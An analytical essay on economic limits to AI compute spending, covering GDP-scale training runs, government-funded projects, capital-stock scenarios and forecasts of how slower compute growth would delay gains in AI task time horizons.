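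Higher compensation for risk would restrain AI investment more. If the return required on AI capital also rose by about 3 percentage points, as in the last row of the table, firms would want about 12 percent less of that capital.

### One training run at 1 percent of GDP

In the 2020 Bio Anchors forecast, Ajeya Cotra assumed that spending on the largest single training run would level off at about 1 percent of GDP. One percent of US GDP in 2026 would be $315 billion. AI companies' capital expenditure is already above 1 percent of GDP, but it has not exceeded Cotra's limit, because it pays for equipment that companies use for years and for many purposes rather than for a single training run.

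OpenAI's largest training runs are probably still far below the ceiling. By the estimate given earlier, about half of its 2026 compute budget, or $25 billion, goes to experiments and training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that training takes a tenth of a developer's research compute. At that share, OpenAI would spend $2.5 billion on training, or less than 0.01 percent of GDP.

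Total spending would probably reach economic limits before a single training run cost 1 percent of GDP. On these assumptions, training takes one twentieth of OpenAI's compute budget, so a run costing 1 percent of GDP would require a total budget of 20 percent of GDP. To reach Cotra's figure with a smaller total budget, developers would have to put a larger share of their compute into one run, which would leave less for customers and experiments.

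### State-funded projects

A government could pay for a project that private investors would not. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) summarizes an estimate that, with spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program, the United States could support a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

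The cost of such a run depends on how fast chips improve. Wells gives an estimated cost of about $63 million for GPT-4, so 10,000 times as much compute at the same price would cost $630 billion. If the amount of compute a dollar buys grew by 40 percent a year for five years, the cost would fall to about $117 billion, or 0.4 percent of current American GDP, which is well below Cotra's ceiling.

Private training runs might become 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's without a state project. If training runs grow fivefold a year, this would take less than six years. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so a private run could reach this size in 2028. A government program might mainly bring that date forward or continue the growth after investors lost confidence. If the program bought chips that companies would otherwise have used, it would add less to the total than its budget suggests.

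Some of the largest AI investments announced by governments rely mostly on private money. President Trump presented the $500 billion Stargate data-center project at the White House in January 2025, but the money was to come from SoftBank, OpenAI and other investors. A month later, the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, and expected private companies and investors to provide €150 billion of it. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 did provide public money, including $39 billion for chip factories. But the $39 billion is spread over several years, is not limited to AI chips, and is less than Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026.

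### Slower growth and lower spending

Spending can keep rising while its growth rate falls. If spending rises 98 percent one year and 37 percent the next, its growth has slowed sharply, but companies still buy more equipment than ever.

By the simple tally used earlier, the five largest companies will own about $1.43 trillion of chips, data centers and other capital at the end of 2026. Replacing the quarter of this capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year costs about $360 billion. The table shows the value of the capital at the end of each year, in billions of dollars.

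| Spending after 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2,580 | 4,960 | 9,760 |
| Grows 37 percent a year | 2,110 | 3,000 | 4,190 |
| Stays at $755 billion | 1,830 | 2,130 | 2,350 |
| Halves in 2027 and stays there | 1,450 | 1,460 | 1,480 |

Companies could therefore cut spending by half without shrinking the stock. Their computing power would still grow, because new chips do more work per dollar than the ones they replace. But computing power may have to keep growing as fast as before for AI progress to continue at its recent pace.

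### How much slower AI might improve

Whitfill and colleagues have made one of the most explicit forecasts of the effects of slower growth in compute. They use the research organization METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

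In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on the efficiency of algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement can be harder to find than the last. If compute grows more slowly, algorithms therefore improve more slowly too. The result is

growth of the time horizon = c × growth of compute

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. The model assumes that compute is the only input to research on algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and let their numbers keep growing, progress slows by about 45 percent instead of 50.

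Part of the model was tested on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, with some leveling off among the largest models. If that leveling is real, a slowdown would delay AI that can do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

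The main forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time is forecast to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it must succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years.

The 2033 date now looks too late. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks can reliably measure. Even if the time horizon then doubled only every five months, it would pass a working month of about 167 hours in the second half of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins. The model behind the 2033 date could still be right about longer tasks, which AI would reach after the slowdown.

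The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow even if companies keep adding compute, because each further gain needs a much larger increase in compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and says adding compute will be "maybe half as big a deal" as before. He expected little slowdown in 2026, partly because he saw room for reinforcement learning to grow about a hundredfold.

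*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that AI could keep improving quickly even if its share of GDP stopped rising. Each year, better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 and better hardware multiplies it by about 1.4, for a combined factor of about 4.2. At that rate, effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years without any increase in spending.

This reply assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year even if compute for experiments grew much more slowly. An estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite implies that algorithmic efficiency grows about 95 percent as fast as research inputs. If better hardware alone increased research inputs 1.4-fold a year, algorithms would also improve only about 1.4-fold a year. Effective compute would then take about three and a half years to grow tenfold, instead of 1.6 years. The slowdown would be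 gradual, since the stock of chips keeps growing for a while after spending levels off.

A more pessimistic forecast, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Developers would then need 20 to 25 years to repeat the growth of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release. They would also have little new human-written text to use, since the paper predicts that it will run out at about the same time.

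Automated research could change these forecasts. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending METR's trend much past one-month tasks, because progress will probably speed up once AI does a large part of AI research. Whitfill and colleagues rule out such a self-sustaining acceleration by assuming that compute, not labor, limits research. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict, so they don't settle whether this assumption is true.
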